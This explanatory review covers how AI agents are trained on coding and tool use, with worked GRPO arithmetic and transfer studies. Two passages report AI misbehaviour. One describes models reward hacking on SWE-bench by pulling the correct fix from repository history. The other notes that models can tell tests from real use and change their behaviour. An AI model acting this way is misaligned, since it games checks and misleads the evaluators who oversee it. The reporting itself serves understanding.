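# Training AI agents intensively on coding and tool use: effects on general ability and on safety evaluation

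## What does it mean to concentrate training on coding and tool use?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most people know these models as chat programs that answer a question and stop, but developers also build them into agents. An agent repeatedly acts through tools, such as a command line or a search engine, and reads the result before acting again. It can find and fix a bug in a program, or search many web pages for a fact. To improve these skills, AI companies now devote much of their models' later-stage training to agent tasks, especially software engineering and tool use. The aim is vertical capability, meaning skill in one field of work. General capability is a looser term for what a model's scores on many different tasks have in common, and researchers dispute whether one underlying ability explains it.

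### From raw text to trained agent

Training runs in stages. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes those stages for a model built by Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company. The model has 309 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), of which 15 billion are active for any given token. Xiaomi has an interest in making its product look good, but its account of the training data is useful even to readers who doubt the scores.

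Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts the next token of a document, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Xiaomi pre-trained its model on 22 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers, mathematics and code. Xiaomi emphasised code even at this stage, favouring whole repositories along with their bug reports and change histories.

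Mid-training has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies the term to any phase between pre-training and the final stages, typically one that mixes specialised data such as code and mathematics into general text. Tu, Zhang and colleagues write in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) that it aims to strengthen chosen abilities while preserving basic ones. Xiaomi used four trillion tokens for this phase, with a larger share of code and about 5% synthetic reasoning data, and then one trillion more to extend the length of text the model can handle. The emphasis on code therefore begins well before the model attempts its first agent task, and a study that measures only the last stage of training starts with a model whose training has already favoured code.

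Everything after this is called post-training. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review that the UK Government commissioned, finds that developers increasingly look to post-training for gains in capability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers or sequences of actions. Xiaomi used millions of examples covering conversation, reasoning, coding and agent work, and its own specialised models wrote the answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes its own attempts instead of imitating examples. A program checks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that passed.

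Xiaomi then trained separate teacher models for search, coding, general tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety, and combined their skills in a single student model by distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's output probabilities. The student writes its own text, and each token gets a training signal equal to the natural logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token divided by the student's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is about +0.69, and the student becomes more likely to produce that token. Xiaomi did this partly because improving one skill in post-training tends to make others worse, which its engineers call the "see-saw" effect.

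### Agents, environments and harnesses

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study that Meta ran with university researchers, formally describes the agent's loop. At step *t* the agent receives a state *s*, such as the contents of a file or a web page, and produces an action *a*, which is a piece of text. The environment returns a reward *r* and a new state, and the loop repeats. In many agent tasks the only reward comes at the end, as 1 for success or 0 for failure.

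An environment is a simulated or sandboxed workplace with tasks and a grader, though some people in the industry count the tasks separately. For the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build environments. One of their examples is a snapshot of a code repository in which some tests fail. The agent must repair the code, and the grader reruns the tests. Another is a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the agent must build a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution.

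The harness is the software around the model that fixes its tools, prompts and control loop. It "calls the model, handles its tool calls, decides when to stop", according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*. Xiaomi's coding harness has a minimal prompt, no set workflow and three tools, which run shell commands, replace text in a file and end the attempt. Other harnesses differ a good deal, and the differences affect test results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Training can tie the model more closely to its harness. A speaker at the AI Engineer conference said that OpenAI and Cursor trained their Codex and Composer models inside the harnesses of the products the models were meant for.

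### How a reward changes the model

A common method for the reinforcement learning stage is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) using a learned reward model to score outputs. In RLVR, a program instead gives each output a score of 1 or 0, for instance by running the code that the model wrote, as *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes.

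Suppose the model makes eight attempts at repairing one bug, and two of them pass the tests. The two passes earn a reward of 1 and the six failures earn 0. The mean reward of the group is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around that mean, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

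- for a pass, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- for a failure, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

A positive advantage makes the tokens of that attempt more probable in future, and a negative one makes them less probable. The positive and negative advantages balance (two times 1.73 against six times 0.58), so the update moves probability from the approaches that failed to those that passed. A pass gets a larger advantage when passes are rarer: +2.65 if only one attempt in eight passes, but +0.38 if seven do. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. For this reason, Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

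GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model by capping the credit for large changes in a token's probability. Developers can add a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, but *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* sets that penalty to zero and describes this as standard practice. Without the penalty, nothing in the formula protects skills that the training tasks don't use.

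The advantage is also the same for every token of an attempt, as *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains. A coding attempt may run to dozens of steps, and the shrewd, pointless and lucky ones all receive the same +1.73. Over many groups of attempts, the update reinforces whatever appears more often in passes than in failures. Some of that will be general habits, such as reproducing a fault before trying to fix it or reading an error message to the end, which could plausibly help with other work.

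Some of what a model learns may be a quirk of the environment. In SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real bug reports from the code-hosting site GitHub, the software packages that recreate each repository for the agent mistakenly included later versions of the code, which contained the correct repair. A model could look up the answer in the repository's history and receive the same reward of 1 as for an honest repair. Xiaomi observed this behaviour in a training experiment with Qwen3-32B, an open model, by counting telltale commands such as the one that lists the full history. It then corrected its training environments and reports that its own model shows no sign of the behaviour. Earning the reward without doing the task as intended is called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked resistance to it first among the qualities of a good environment.

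### Why code and tools come first

Code suits this kind of training because tests can grade it automatically. Anthropic's guide describes graders written in code as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible. They are also brittle, since a valid solution can fail if it does not match the pattern the test checks for. Many tool-use tasks can be graded in a similar way. If an agent's job is to book a flight, a program can check the airline's simulated database for the reservation, regardless of what the agent claims to have done.

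A research report has no equivalent of a test suite. Experts may disagree about whether a report is comprehensive. A language model can grade it against a rubric, but this costs more than running tests, gives results that vary from run to run, and needs calibration against human judges. Even in code, tests capture only part of what engineers value, so solutions of different quality can earn the same reward. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests while some make better design decisions than others.

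Customers also pay for this work. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to an unnamed source in CNA's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. The article credits the company's coding agent with helping to attract steady business from enterprises. Citing the company's filing for a stock-market listing, Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that enterprise users of Claude who do not write code average under $75 a month. That figure alone does not show how large the gap between the two groups is, but the commercial incentive to focus on code is clear. Barber and Denain also describe coding as a huge market, and they expect the next growth in environments to come from office work such as expense reports, spreadsheets and customer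 databases, much of which is also tool use with a checkable result.

The sums involved are large. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a single training task at $200 to $2,000, and The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Most of this market operates behind closed doors, which makes Xiaomi's figures valuable. For the agent part of its reinforcement learning, the company assembled:

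| Kind of agent work | Tasks | How Xiaomi built them |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 120,000 | Real environments; 90,000 real prompts and 30,000 synthetic ones |
| Web search | 150,000 | Real environments; synthetic questions with checkable answers |
| General tool use | 50,000 | Synthetic applications and synthetic prompts |

Coding makes up a little over a third of the 320,000 tasks, and search nearly half. Task counts are only a rough guide to effort, because a long repair job can use far more computing power than a short search. Xiaomi also ran reinforcement learning outside agent work, on single-answer problems in mathematics, code and logic, and on the helpfulness and safety of ordinary conversation, with a language model judging the last two. Concentrating training on coding and tool use is therefore a matter of how much weight they get, which can differ between developers who describe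 their methods in the same words.

### How far a gain can travel

When a developer reports that training "generalises", the claim can mean several things. The model faced something new in the test, but the new element may be as small as a fresh bug or as large as a different sort of intellectual work. Four levels need separating, shown here for a model that learned to repair bugs from GitHub in one harness:

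| Level | What such a test might contain |
|---|---|
| New tasks in the same environment | Bugs absent from the training set, with the same tools and the same kind of grader |
| A new benchmark or harness for the same work | Bug repair from another collection of tasks, or inside a commercial coding product |
| A new kind of agent work | Handling a customer's refund, or shopping on a simulated website |
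| Non-agent abilities | Factual knowledge, or the quality of a piece of writing |

Liu and colleagues divide generalisation more coarsely, into in-domain and cross-domain, and observe that much of the published evidence for generalisation from reinforcement learning is in-domain. Their account of in-domain testing shows why a finer scale helps. Their informal example is a model that trains on Amazon and shops on eBay, but their formal definition covers only unseen tasks within one environment. Moving from Amazon to eBay changes the pages and menus but not the work, and a model that had learned the quirks of one site could fail on the other. Success on new tasks in the same environment does not rule out this failure, because any quirk that helped in training is still present in the test.

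Such studies usually measure pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves on its first attempt. Transfer is the change in that share, or in another score, on tasks unlike those in the training, and it can be negative. Xiaomi reports that its coding training improved results on other agent tasks and on general reasoning, while Liu and colleagues saw scores in unfamiliar environments fall as scores in the training environment rose.

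### What safety evaluations measure

A safety evaluation is a test that helps determine whether a model is safe to release, and under what restrictions. One kind checks for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into a computer network or give real help to someone building a weapon. Evaluators try to draw out the most the model can do, because a criminal with time and good tools might do the same. The International AI Safety Report 2026 recommends capability evaluations, among other practices, according to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

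The other kind tests how the model behaves. A model may be able to write an attack program but refuse to do so, or it may complete a harmless task by deleting files it had no permission to touch. The evaluator wants to see the model's typical behaviour, which is hard to obtain because some models can now tell a test from real use and adjust their behaviour to suit, according to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

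Concentrated training complicates tests of both ability and safety. Evaluators who judge a model by its general scores, or by a single index that combines many benchmarks, could overlook an improvement in only one field. They could also mistake a high coding score for evidence of broad ability. A model that refuses harmful requests in chat may have spent much of its later training running commands and editing files, and a chat test does not reproduce that setting. This raises the questions of whether gains from training on code and tools spread to other work and, if they do not, whether the tests can detect that.

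## Does training on mathematics and short coding problems improve other reasoning?

Transfer is simplest to study in tasks that need only one answer. The model reads a problem, writes out its reasoning and finishes with a number, a word or a piece of code, without tools or a second turn. Because such training is fairly cheap, researchers can train copies of one model on different subjects and test every copy on all of them. Most of this work dates from 2025 and used small open models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Few of these models had more than 32 billion parameters, compared with 309 billion for Xiaomi's model.

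Training on mathematics often improves coding, and training on code sometimes improves mathematics. Gains in other subjects are less predictable, and some of the largest seem to come from the model learning to format its answers as the grader expects.

### Released models before and after reinforcement learning

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive" reasoning, which meant medical, legal and financial questions and checking claims against tables. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.19 points in the rest. Models trained only on code gained 9.49 points on code and 15.44 on mathematics. Across models trained on mathematics, code or both, scores on the knowledge tasks fell by only 0.27 points.

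The code figures are large but are weak evidence of transfer. The 9.49 matches the mean change across just three models, whose changes were +4.61, −6.27 and +30.12. The model with the largest gain started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which scored 0.5% on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, before the training and 76.8% after it. The 3-billion-parameter version of the same coding model scored 67.3% without reinforcement learning, so the larger version could probably do the exercises before the training but did not give its answers in a form that the grader could read. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, similarly rose from 11.4% to 80.1%, and this one model accounts for most of the 15.44.

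The −0.27 is an average of large gains and large losses. One 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics and code fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, a test of judging whether a statement about a table is true. Guessing would get about half right, so 7% almost certainly means the model had stopped giving readable answers.

Released models also differ in their data, methods and starting points, which makes it hard to say what caused a change. Hu and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They used GRPO to train one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge questions, with 40,000 problems each. No copy improved significantly outside its own subject, and the mathematics and code copies got significantly worse outside theirs. The mathematics copy gained 3.13 points in mathematics and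 lost 1.81 in other subjects, but it improved on several coding tests, for instance from 17.5% to 20.3% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. The code copy fell from 74.7% to 70.0% on GSM8K, a mathematics test.

Two details weaken the conclusion that gains stay within the trained domain. First, repeating the mathematics training on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct raised scores outside mathematics by 1.41 points, a small but statistically significant gain. Second, the copy trained on 40,000 knowledge questions got worse at the knowledge benchmarks, so the failure of mathematics or code training to raise those scores is weak evidence against transfer. Among the knowledge benchmarks, all three copies had their largest loss on the same finance benchmark, which may have its own peculiarities.

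### Which subjects gain from outside training

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", where the model works out what a short program will output. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved after training on almost any of the other subjects, while performance in logic, simulation and tables improved mainly after training on the same subject. The pattern was similar at both sizes. Within mathematics and code, training on other subjects raised scores most on the easier tests and considerably less on hard ones such as LiveCodeBench.

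For each run, the team kept the checkpoint with the best average score across all the test tasks, which favours versions that transfer well. The side effects of training on mathematics also differed considerably depending on which problems were used. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition paper, after training on harder problems, against 15.8% after training on an unfiltered mixture. But on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, it scored 73.1% after training on the harder problems, against 82.3% for the mixture.

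Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, compared two versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the base model, fresh from pre-training, and the instruction-tuned model, which Alibaba had already taught to follow requests. Ten thousand mathematics problems raised the base model's average on two kinds of logic puzzle from 9.07% to 24.08%, and the instruction-tuned model's from 20.82% to 27.33%. Code suffered in both, falling from 67.46% to 60.60% and from 72.87% to 65.82%. For the base model, though, the average hides a rise on HumanEval (70.12% to 82.00%) and a collapse on MBPP (64.80% to 39.20%), two tests of much the same skill. Training on 12,000 coding problems had different effects on the two versions:

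| Test | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 56.40 → 50.80 | 69.00 → 72.00 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.00 → 6.67 | 13.33 → 16.67 |
| CountDown (reach a target number by arithmetic) | 1.05 → 0.04 | 24.35 → 22.59 |
| Knights and knaves (who is lying?) | 17.86 → 13.85 | 10.14 → 17.57 |
| Zebra puzzles (fill a grid from clues) | 0.27 → 31.24 | 31.50 → 32.14 |

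The AIME changes amount to one question out of 30. On Zebra puzzles, code training raised the base model's score by 31 points, but the instruction-tuned version already scored that much and barely improved. Another experiment by Li and colleagues helps to explain this. They took models trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles and changed only the template, the fixed text around each question that specifies how to set out the reasoning and answer. The base model scored 30.69% on Zebra puzzles with the template from training and 0.56% with Qwen's usual template. The instruction-tuned model's score on MATH500 fell from 73.20% to 1.80%. That drop is larger than any transfer effect in this literature, so a large rise from a score near zero is weak evidence of better reasoning.

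The instruction-tuned columns are safer to rely on, and they show modest transfer from code to mathematics and a larger gain on one of the two puzzles. Small tests also add uncertainty. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a score of 75% has a sampling error of nearly 7 points either way.

The most optimistic results come from *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), which introduced an open library of over 100 programs that generate and mark puzzles. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of puzzle and tested it on others. Training on games raised the model's algebra score from 23.83% to 45.61%, and training on algorithmic tasks raised it to 52.89%. The paper reports results for 16 of the 29 possible cross-category pairings, and scores improved in 13 of them. It concludes that RLVR develops transferable reasoning, but the gain from games is hard to explain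 that way. In a separate run, training on games raised accuracy on an unseen game from zero to only 3.3%, so the model had learned little about games that it could have carried over to algebra.

Stojanovski and colleagues also trained two models on the library's mathematics tasks and tested them on established benchmarks. On MATH, a large set of competition problems, the Qwen model's score rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's rose from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K, both models gained 0.5 points, less than the standard error.

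### Larger and newer models

Small models may simply be bad at generalising. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this by training Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems, and ran each configuration three times. Within mathematics, the share of problems a model got wrong, *L*, fell predictably with the amount of training data, *D*:

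log *L* = −*k* log *D* + *E*

*E* is a constant for each model size, and *k* measures how efficiently the model learns. For base models, the team's fit gives *k* = 0.163 / (1 + 17/*N*), where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the data would cut a 7-billion-parameter model's errors by about 3% and a 72-billion-parameter model's by about 9%.

The larger models learned mathematics faster but did not transfer more of it to other tasks. Scores on HumanEval and on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from many disciplines, stayed nearly flat at every size. On Zebra puzzles, the larger models got worse as training went on, especially the 14-billion-parameter ones. The flat HumanEval curves deserve more weight than the 12-point rise Li and colleagues saw in a single model, because they cover seven model sizes with three runs each. The team trained only on mathematics,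 so these results do not show what happens after training on code.

A result from September 2026 gives a somewhat better picture of transfer between mathematics and code. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *ROSS*, worked with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time. They trained one copy on 3,000 mathematics problems and another on 12,000 code problems, as a first step towards testing a different technique. The changes below come from subtracting the original model's averages, assuming that the same benchmarks lie behind each average:

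| Training | Change in mathematics | Change in code |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | +2.38 | +1.49 |
| Code problems | +1.38 | +2.37 |

Each copy achieved around 60% of the gain that direct training produced. These gains are small, however, and scores can vary by as much between checkpoints. After two more epochs (passes through the data) of code training, the score on one coding benchmark fell by 1.71 points and the score on the other rose by 2.15. After mathematics training, the score on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, fell from 34.10% to 33.30%. Like the older figures, the 2026 figures indicate that training on mathematics can improve coding and vice versa, but they show no sign of a broad improvement.

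### Reinforcement learning against imitation

Transfer also depends on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, some with reinforcement learning and others with supervised fine-tuning. The copies trained with reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while fine-tuning often damaged general abilities. Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-tuning having changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did.

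This explanation makes sense, because a model's own attempts are closer to what it would normally write than someone else's examples are. Zhang and colleagues found that their model assigned much higher probability to its own earlier attempts than to solutions by GLM-5.2, another company's model. When they fine-tuned the mathematics-trained copy on selected parts of its own successful attempts, its average code score rose from 41.21% to 44.24%, although the data contained no coding problems. Scores in other subjects can therefore rise when a model is trained to imitate itself. The harm that Huan and colleagues saw may have more to do with unfamiliar text than with fine-tuning itself.

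### Does RLVR teach reasoning or bring it out?

RLVR might improve other reasoning by teaching habits that are useful in many subjects, such as checking a step or working through cases. Or it might make the model more likely to use abilities that it gained in pre-training but showed only occasionally. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that RLVR mainly brings out existing ability.

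Their argument depends on the difference between pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose a model solves problem A half the time and problem B 5% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 27.5%, but with 64 attempts it will almost certainly solve A and has a 96% chance of solving B, so its average pass@64 is 98%. Suppose training then makes it solve A every time and never solve B. Pass@1 rises to 50%, and pass@64 drops to 50%. The trained model succeeds more often on a single attempt but can solve fewer problems. According to Cheng and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning failed to improve pass@k when *k* was large, and concluded that it makes correct lines of reasoning more frequent without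 adding new ones.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with models trained on all six of their subjects. On AIME, the base model caught up with the trained 7-billion-parameter model at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but the trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base throughout. On Zebra puzzles, both trained models solved problems that their base models did not, which suggests that they learned something new in training. The training data included Zebra puzzles, however, so this result isn't evidence of transfer. Answer format may also have played a part, because three other 7-billion-parameter models, trained mainly on mathematics and science, scored 1% or less on these puzzles, and a wrong but readable grid would normally earn some partial credit.

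If RLVR teaches reusable reasoning, the subjects that gain should be the ones that resemble the training. Hu and colleagues favour this view. They labelled the steps in worked solutions (planning, calculating, checking and so on) and found that the mix of steps in code is closer to that in mathematics than to that in knowledge questions. But in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, simulation problems still needed their own training data, even though they consist of reading Python programs. Similarity also doesn't explain why training on games improved algebra so much more than it improved play at an unseen game.

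If RLVR brings out existing ability, subjects that were common in pre-training should improve almost regardless of what the model practises on. That would explain why mathematics, code and science improved whatever the model was trained on. Cheng and colleagues did not measure how much of each subject Qwen2.5 had seen, so this remains their hypothesis. They cite supporting experiments in which random or even deliberately wrong rewards, or training on a single example, raised mathematics scores, though such training can hardly have taught the model mathematics. These effects were strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families, and the contrast between Qwen and Llama in the *REASONING GYM* experiment is consistent with this. The heavy use of Qwen in this research may therefore have made transfer look easier than it is.

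Some gains are harder to explain by existing ability alone. After Li and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned model on mathematics, its score on knights and knaves puzzles rose from 10.14% to 25.00%, although its score on Zebra puzzles fell slightly. Overall, the evidence suggests that RLVR can teach new skills in the subject it trains, but that most of the gains in other subjects come from abilities the model already had. That kind of transfer can only make the model more reliable at things it can already sometimes do.

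Newer models may still be some way below that ceiling. Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 98 of the hardest problems in their 2026 mathematics training set, all of which it had solved at least once during training. After training, 37.7% of its single attempts succeeded, but with 32 attempts at each problem it solved 97 of the 98 at least once.

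## Does training an agent on one kind of work improve it at other kinds?

Training on agent work has more potential to transfer than training on single-answer problems. An agent that repairs a program and one that reconciles two spreadsheets need different knowledge, but both have to keep track of a list of requirements, read what their tools return and notice when a step has failed. If training improves those skills, the agent could also get better at work that the training never included. Several companies reported such gains in 2026, in models with more than 100 billion parameters. Many of the gains are larger than those from training on mathematics and short coding problems. However, almost all of them were in agent work, and every company that measured them was testing its own tasks or its own model.

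### Coding on unfamiliar benchmarks

The closest kind of transfer is from one set of coding tasks to another. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) reports a test of this by Surge AI, a company that sells training data and environments to AI developers. Surge used Kimi K2.7 Code, an open coding model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. It trained the model by reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks written by its experts. In 1,000 of these, the agent received a real code repository and a request for a change. In the other 700, it worked at a command line to produce a specified result. The model went through the tasks about once, and the training changed only a small set of added parameters.

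The reward for each attempt was

*R* = *G* × (new checks passed / all new checks)

where *G* is 1 if every test of the software's existing behaviour still passes, and 0 if any of them fails. An attempt that meets 3 of 12 new checks earns 0.25. An attempt that meets all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing functions earns nothing. The command-line tasks had no existing behaviour to protect, so *G* was always 1 there.

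Partial credit matters most on hard tasks. As in the GRPO example, the model learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward when all eight attempts in a group get the same result. If the model solves a task with probability *q* on each attempt, the chance of this is *q*⁸ + (1 − *q*)⁸, which is 43% when *q* is 0.1 and 66% when *q* is 0.05. With partial credit, training can rank eight failed attempts by how close each one came. Partial credit alone would also reward a model for breaking an old feature to add a new one, but *G* prevents this.

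The trained model scored higher on all six benchmarks that the team ran:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before (%) | After (%) | 95% interval for the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairs across several files) | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 | −0.2 to +9.7 |
| DeepSWE (new features in existing software) | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 | −0.2 to +24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 | +1.8 to +26.8 |
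| Terminal-Bench 3 (harder, longer command-line work) | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 | +2.5 to +20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (a revision of version 3) | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 | +0.6 to +16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon (complete software systems) | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 | −3.2 to +42.3 |

Three of the intervals include zero. The SWE-Marathon gain amounts to five solved tasks instead of one. It looks the most dramatic because experts estimate that some of the benchmark's tasks would take a person up to 400 hours, far longer than anything in the training. Pooling the benchmarks gives firmer evidence. The average gain is 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0, when the two overlapping versions of Terminal-Bench are counted once. That interval accounts for luck in which tasks each model solved, but not for variation between training runs, because Surge ran the training only once.

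The evidence for transfer to a new harness is weaker than for transfer to new tasks. Four of the six benchmarks used the same type of minimal, command-line harness as training. SWE-Marathon, with its four extra tasks, ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding product. Terminal-Bench 2.1 also used an unfamiliar harness, but its "before" score came from a public leaderboard, not from Surge's own run. Surge did run the original model on DeepSWE, where it scored 26.5% against the leaderboard's 31.0%, so a change of set-up alone can shift a score by several points. The leaderboard figure made the gain on DeepSWE look smaller, but the direction of the error on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is unknown.

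All six benchmarks consist of software or command-line work. Terminal-Bench includes tasks in science, security and hardware, but the agent still does them all by writing and running code. The study therefore gives no information about general ability, and it would have missed any loss in customer service, writing or factual knowledge.

### From one tool-using job to another

An earlier Surge project trained GLM 4.6, another open model, on customer-support tasks in a simulated company, using one pass of reinforcement learning (Mehta, *Corecraft*, 2026). The agent had 23 tools, including ones to search orders, process returns and check whether the parts of a computer build are compatible (*EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, 2026). Its pass rate on unseen tasks in the same company rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. GPT-5.1, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, scored 36.86% at its high setting.

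Outside that company, the trained model gained 7.4% on the retail part of τ²-Bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer, and 4.5% on a test of making several function calls at once. The retail test is a new environment, but the job is much the same as in training, since both involve orders and returns. Mehta credits the transfer to varied and difficult tasks, grading criteria written by experts, and realistic workflows, which are the features that Surge sells. The experiment doesn't show that these features caused the gain, because it didn't include a comparison with a cheaper or less realistic environment.

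*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects of tool-use training in more detail. Amazon's engineers put GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, through eight stages of post-training. After most stages, they compared the model with the previous checkpoint. The tool-use stage used about 2,000 tasks set in synthetic workplaces, each with its own database and typically about 35 tools. In one workplace, a simulated music-streaming service, the agent has to build a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. A program then inspects the database and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

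After this stage, the score on MCP-Atlas, a set of multi-step tasks that use 36 real tool servers, rose from 34.95% to 42.75%. The agent had practised only on synthetic services, so this is good evidence of transfer to new tools. The score on the τ²-Bench retail tasks rose from 74.00% to 83.80%, but customer service was not new to the model, because its earlier fine-tuning data included AReaL-tau2-data, a public dataset named after the benchmark. A search found no copied test items, so the concern is only the model's familiarity with this kind of task.

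Chang and colleagues also checked abilities outside agent work:

- GPQA, a set of difficult science questions: +3.03 points
- LiveCodeBench: +2.15
- IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit: +1.43
- AIME 2026: +0.52

All four scores rose, but by no more than the measurements can vary. The starting checkpoint's GPQA score is 71.1% in one part of the report and 73.36% in another. When the team tested an earlier checkpoint twice on AIME 2025 under the same conditions, the scores differed by 4.6 points. The safest reading is that training on 2,000 tool-use tasks did not visibly harm these abilities and may have helped a little.

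### From office work to software

Another Surge study found a larger gain. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 office tasks and then tested it on software engineering. The office tasks involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web searches and file management, but no software engineering. A successful attempt usually took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use.

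The original model rarely completed any of these tasks, so reinforcement learning would have had few successes to reinforce. The team therefore began with supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 high-scoring attempts by a different model, Kimi K2.6. They then used reinforcement learning on the same 363 tasks, giving partial credit for each criterion an attempt met.

| Test | Kind of work | Before (%) | After (%) |
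|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out tasks from the same collection | Office work | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many different tools | 22.2 | 31.8 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| BFCL-V4 | Function calling | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 20.5 | 26.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 44.9 | 47.7 |

The SWE-Bench Pro result matters most. The Terminal-Bench gain is only two or three tasks, and Toolathlon is closer to the training than its name suggests, since Surge modelled its training tasks partly on that benchmark and reused some of its tool servers.

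The difference between these two models on software tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance. In a companion paper on the same training run, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) count 77 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed. A gain of 5.8 points on 731 tasks is a net gain of about 42 tasks, so the trained model must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. If training had made no difference, those 112 changed results should have split roughly evenly, and a split of 77 to 35 is about four standard deviations from even. But as with the coding study, there was only one full training run.

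It is unclear how different the office tasks were from software work. The training collection included work in a terminal with bash, the standard command language, and an agent on SWE-Bench Pro spends much of its time typing such commands. The fine-tuning examples are a bigger problem because, although they covered only office tasks, they came from Kimi K2.6, which had very probably been trained on a great deal of software engineering. The model fine-tuned on them may have learned Kimi's general way of working as well as its answers. Surge did not test the model after fine-tuning alone, so the result can't be credited to reinforcement learning on office work.

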